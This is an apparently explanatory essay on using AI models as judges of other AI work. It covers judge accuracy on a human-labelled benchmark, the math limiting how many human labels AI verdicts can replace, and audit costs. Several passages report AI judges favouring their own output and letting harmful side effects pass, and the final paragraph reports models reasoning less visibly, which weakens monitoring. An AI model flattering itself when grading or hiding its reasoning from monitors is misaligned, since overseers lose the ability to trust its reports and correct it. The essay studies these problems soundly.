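Professional annotators wrote pairs of closely related instructions and recorded themselves carrying out both. A recording counts as a success when shown with its own instruction and as a failure when shown with the other. The failures therefore look like competent work. In one, the instruction asks for a logo with a triangle, but the recording shows someone drawing a pentagon, recolouring it neatly and exporting the file.

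This produced 1,373 judging tasks, made up of 523 successes and 850 failures. The median task had 121 steps.

Building the answer key took about 6,080 hours of human work, with 3,400 spent designing and recording the tasks and 2,677.5 spent reviewing the recordings. The 850 recordings last 166 hours in total, so reviewing them took about 16 times as long as watching them would, or just over three hours per recording. Reviewers still could not resolve their doubts about 327 of the 850 intended successes, and the researchers left those out.

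To find the hardest tasks, Lù and colleagues had three other models each judge every task eight times. They put a task in the harder subset if at most 18 of the 24 verdicts were right. They scored the judges by balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures, so random guessing scores 50%.

| Judge, with tools for searching the recording | Harder subset (528 tasks) | Successes accepted | Failures rejected | Easier subset (683 tasks) |
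|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.9% | 71.8% | 90.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.7% | 65.6% | 89.7% | 86.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.0% | 76.7% | 75.4% | 94.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 70.4% | 75.3% | 65.4% | 93.6% |

Tools helped some judges and hurt others. When the models received the whole recording at once, GPT-5.5 scored only 68.6%, while Qwen 3.6 27B's score rose to 77.6%. All these models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

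A judge with these error rates can let many failures into a training set. Suppose an agent succeeds at 200 of 1,000 tasks, and a developer wants to train it further on the runs that GPT-5.5 accepts. At its error rates on the harder subset, GPT-5.5 would accept 144 of the 200 successes and 80 of the 800 failures, so more than a third of the training examples would be failures.

Unwanted side effects were the hardest kind of failure to identify. GPT-5.5 rejected the recording and named the right kind of failure in 77.7% of cases where the main task had failed, but in only 24.1% of cases where the task had succeeded but caused some harm along the way. No other judge with tools exceeded 12.1% on side effects. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, approved a recording in which someone posted a project update to an all-staff channel without being instructed to. These figures understate how often judges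 reject harmful runs, because they exclude rejections made for the wrong reason. The low scores on side effects still matter, because learning which side effects people mind is a large part of learning what they value.

A GPT-5.5 verdict cost about 40 cents. At $20 an hour, the roughly three hours of human review would cost $63, more than 150 times as much. The real saving is probably smaller, because a routine human check would be quicker than a review meant to produce an answer key.

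The failures were also all near misses. None were crashes or agents stuck in loops, which a judge might catch more easily. And Lù and colleagues did not measure how often independent reviewers agreed, so nobody knows how well a person would have scored on the same tasks. On GDPval's professional tasks, OpenAI's automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, fairly close to the 71% of the time that experts agreed with each other.

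### Judges that prefer their own work

AI judges make some systematic errors. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that the models Epoch AI tested preferred their own output to better human work. None of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. If a developer had relied on the models to grade themselves, the results would have been more flattering.

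Researchers have documented this self-preference in AI judges since 2023, and have found that the judges also favour long answers and lists. A judge also tends to favour an AI trained on data written by models closely related to the judge. *EuroExec* (2026), which compared AIs with experts on business decisions, tried one leading model as a judge and found the familiar biases at the first attempt.

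More labels do not correct a judge's bias toward its own style. Suppose a judge gives half a point extra to any answer in its own style. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it will prefer its own style in 62% of pairs where the two answers are equally good, and the reward model would learn this preference. Human raters have different tastes, so some of them cancel out, but when one AI labels everything, the same tastes affect every label.

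*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that most systems treat an AI judge's output as the truth or apply rough corrections, such as asking the same question in several ways. Checking one AI against another can be circular. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of the 54 code samples used to test a judge. A model from the same family as the judge, calibrated on those scores, labelled the other 39. High agreement on those 39 could mean that both models were right or that they shared a mistake.

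### Why a weak judge saves at most half the labels

Developers can correct a judge's bias if people label some of the same outputs. Suppose an AI judge approves 85% of 100,000 answers. People check 500 of them, chosen at random, and approve 4 percentage points more than the judge did on those 500. The corrected estimate is 89%:

estimate = AI approval rate + average difference between human and AI verdicts

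The correction rests on only 500 human labels, and its uncertainty remains however many answers the AI judges. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much such methods can save. With unlimited AI verdicts and the best possible weighting, each human label is worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

ordinary human labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. They prove that ρ² cannot exceed one half when the judge is right no more often than the AI it evaluates. The factor is then at most 2, so AI verdicts can at best halve the number of human labels.

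For example, suppose an AI gets 900 of 1,000 answers right. A judge rejects all 100 wrong answers but also 100 right ones, so it too is right 90% of the time. All its approvals are correct, but only half of its 200 rejections are, so people have to check the rejections. The formula gives a factor of 1.8. A judge that approved everything would also be right 90% of the time, but its verdicts would be useless and the factor would be 1.

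A judge's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much human work it saves. Even a mostly accurate judge can rank models in the wrong order. GPT-4 answered 84% of a set of exam questions correctly, and Dorner and colleagues used its answers as the key for grading stronger models. They created some of these models artificially by correcting Claude's mistakes, and GPT-4's key ranked those models in reverse order. Whenever they corrected a mistake that GPT-4 had also made, the improved model's answer no longer matched the key, so it lost a point.

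The factor-of-two limit depends on several assumptions:

- People and the judge give each output a simple pass or fail. Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for judges that give probabilities, but only for one method of correction.
- The final estimate has to be unbiased.
- People label a random sample of outputs, instead of concentrating on the doubtful ones.
- The judge makes at least as many mistakes as the AI it evaluates.

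The last assumption matters most. If the judge makes only a fraction ε as many mistakes as the AI it evaluates, the limit rises to 2/ε. For an AI that fails 20% of the time and a judge that errs 1% of the time, ε is 0.05 and the limit is 40. Judges can be that good when checking is much easier than doing the work, or when a strong AI evaluates a weak one. In the experiments, however, savings exceeded twofold only when leading models judged much weaker ones and, slightly, in one other case where the judge gave probabilities. Earlier studies that used the method with AI judges also all saved less than half the labels.

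The theorem applies to measuring how good an AI is after training, not to the training itself. An AI can learn useful behaviour from biased labels, as the chatbots in Lee's experiment did, and no similar proof limits how many training labels AI feedback can replace. The limit on measurement is most restrictive for the newest AIs, because no better judge exists to evaluate them. Dorner and colleagues point out that this limit also applies to cheap human labels. If crowdworkers are less accurate than the AI they assess, their labels can replace at most half of the experts' labels.

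### What it costs to check a judge

A developer who relies on an AI judge needs to know how often it is wrong. Suppose people check n of its verdicts, chosen at random, and find no errors. If the judge's true error rate were p, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest error rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the 95% upper bound on the error rate, p, is roughly 3/n. It therefore takes 300 checks with no errors to show that the judge errs at most 1% of the time. The table shows the cost at $90 an hour for checks that take a minute, 1.8 hours (the average review in GDPval) and 11 hours (27% of a working week).

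| Upper bound on the error rate | Clean checks needed | One minute each | 1.8 hours each | 11 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | $450 | $49,000 | $300,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | $4,500 | $490,000 | $3 million |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | $45,000 | $4.9 million | $30 million |

The number of human checks needed does not depend on how many labels the AI judge produces. Three hundred checks are enough for a million labels or a billion, as long as the checked labels are a random sample. This is the strongest argument for AI feedback, because the human share of the judging can become tiny.

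But to pass reliably, a judge needs an error rate well below the 1% bound. A judge that errs once in 1,000 verdicts would fail an audit of 300 checks about a quarter of the time. If the sample contains one error, the developer needs about 474 checks in total to reach the same bound. A judge only as good as the best one in AgentHorizon would make dozens of errors in 300 checks on the harder tasks, so the audit could estimate its error rate but couldn't show that it was below 1%.

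Human checkers also make mistakes. The experts in GDPval were each right about 82% of the time, an estimate based on how often they agreed with each other. If such experts checked a perfect judge 300 times, it would seem wrong in about 54 cases, and somebody would have to settle each one. Human verdicts could establish an error rate of 0.01% only if they were wrong less than once in 10,000. For many questions about values, no group of people is that reliable, and some of those questions may have no right answer.

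Checking an AI judge also takes more human work when failures are rare. If 5% of an AI's outputs are harmful, 300 random checks will include about 15 harmful ones. A judge that caught all 15 could still be missing up to 18% of harmful outputs. Lowering that limit to 1% would require people to find 300 harmful outputs, which takes about 6,000 random checks. Developers can save time by creating failures on purpose, as Lù and colleagues did by swapping instructions, but then the audit covers only the kinds of failure the developers thought of.

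Finally, a random sample shows only how well the judge performs on the outputs the sample was drawn from. Training against a judge makes the outputs it wrongly rates highly more common, so a judge that passed its audit before training may fail one afterwards. Developers have to repeat the audit on the trained AI's outputs, and again for each new model. *EuroExec* predicts that repeat audits will get harder over time, because an organisation loses access to the experts from the first round.

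### Whose values does an AI judge pass on?

A principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" leaves nearly all the decisions to the AI judge that applies it. The judge has to decide whether a blunt medical answer does more harm than a vague one, along with thousands of similar questions that the principle's writers never considered. Its standard of harm comes mostly from human writing and earlier human feedback, so in a loose sense the values are still human. But nobody chose whose writing would count most, and training may have changed the values the judge learned from it.

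Some evidence suggests that written principles steer the outcome. The last rewriting step in *Teaching Claude Why* used the constitution and accounted for most of the improvement. The choice of model also mattered. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 write the data instead of the more capable Claude Opus 4, because Opus 4 was more likely to misbehave in the dilemmas. If a constitution fully determined the labels, it would not matter which capable model applied it. The researchers could choose sensibly only because they already had a test of each model's behaviour.

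A developer could separate the principle's influence from the judge's by keeping the pairs of answers fixed and changing the principle. If the judge reverses many of its choices, the principle affects the labels. If it makes the same choices under very different principles, the labels mainly reflect the judge. Swapping the judge while keeping the principle would show how much the labels depend on which AI is the judge.

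Neither experiment would reveal an error that all available judges share. An AI judge that reads an agent's report can mistake a convincing report for good work, just as a human rater can. AI feedback would then repeat that error millions of times, at a few cents per judgment.

### The work that remains for people

As AI judges take over individual comparisons, people move to work in which one decision affects many labels, such as writing the principles. Anthropic colleagues and outside reviewers contributed to *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes itself as the final authority on Anthropic's vision for Claude. Writing the principles doesn't take longer as the number of labels grows, but agreeing on the text would take longer if more people had a say.

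People also have to settle hard cases. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, these were the sentences where the AI was least confident. Critiques and debates can help people with the hardest ones. Splitting the work this way depends on the AI being unsure when it is wrong. An AI that confidently prefers its own style would never send the mistakes this causes to a person.

Much human judgment now goes into tests that developers can reuse. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, such as deception and flattery. The agents' best methods did better than those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting from human ideas did not improve the agents' results. But the agents could work alone because public benchmarks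 already defined what counted as deception or flattery, and people had decided what those benchmarks should measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose these problems partly for that reason, and contrast them with tasks where flawed human judgment could let an AI's errors pass unnoticed.

Auditing may be the hardest part to hand over to AI, and it is also becoming harder for people. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. An auditor who reads only what an AI wrote may see a good answer without the reasons behind it. Anthropic's team is working on tools that examine the model's internal activity instead.
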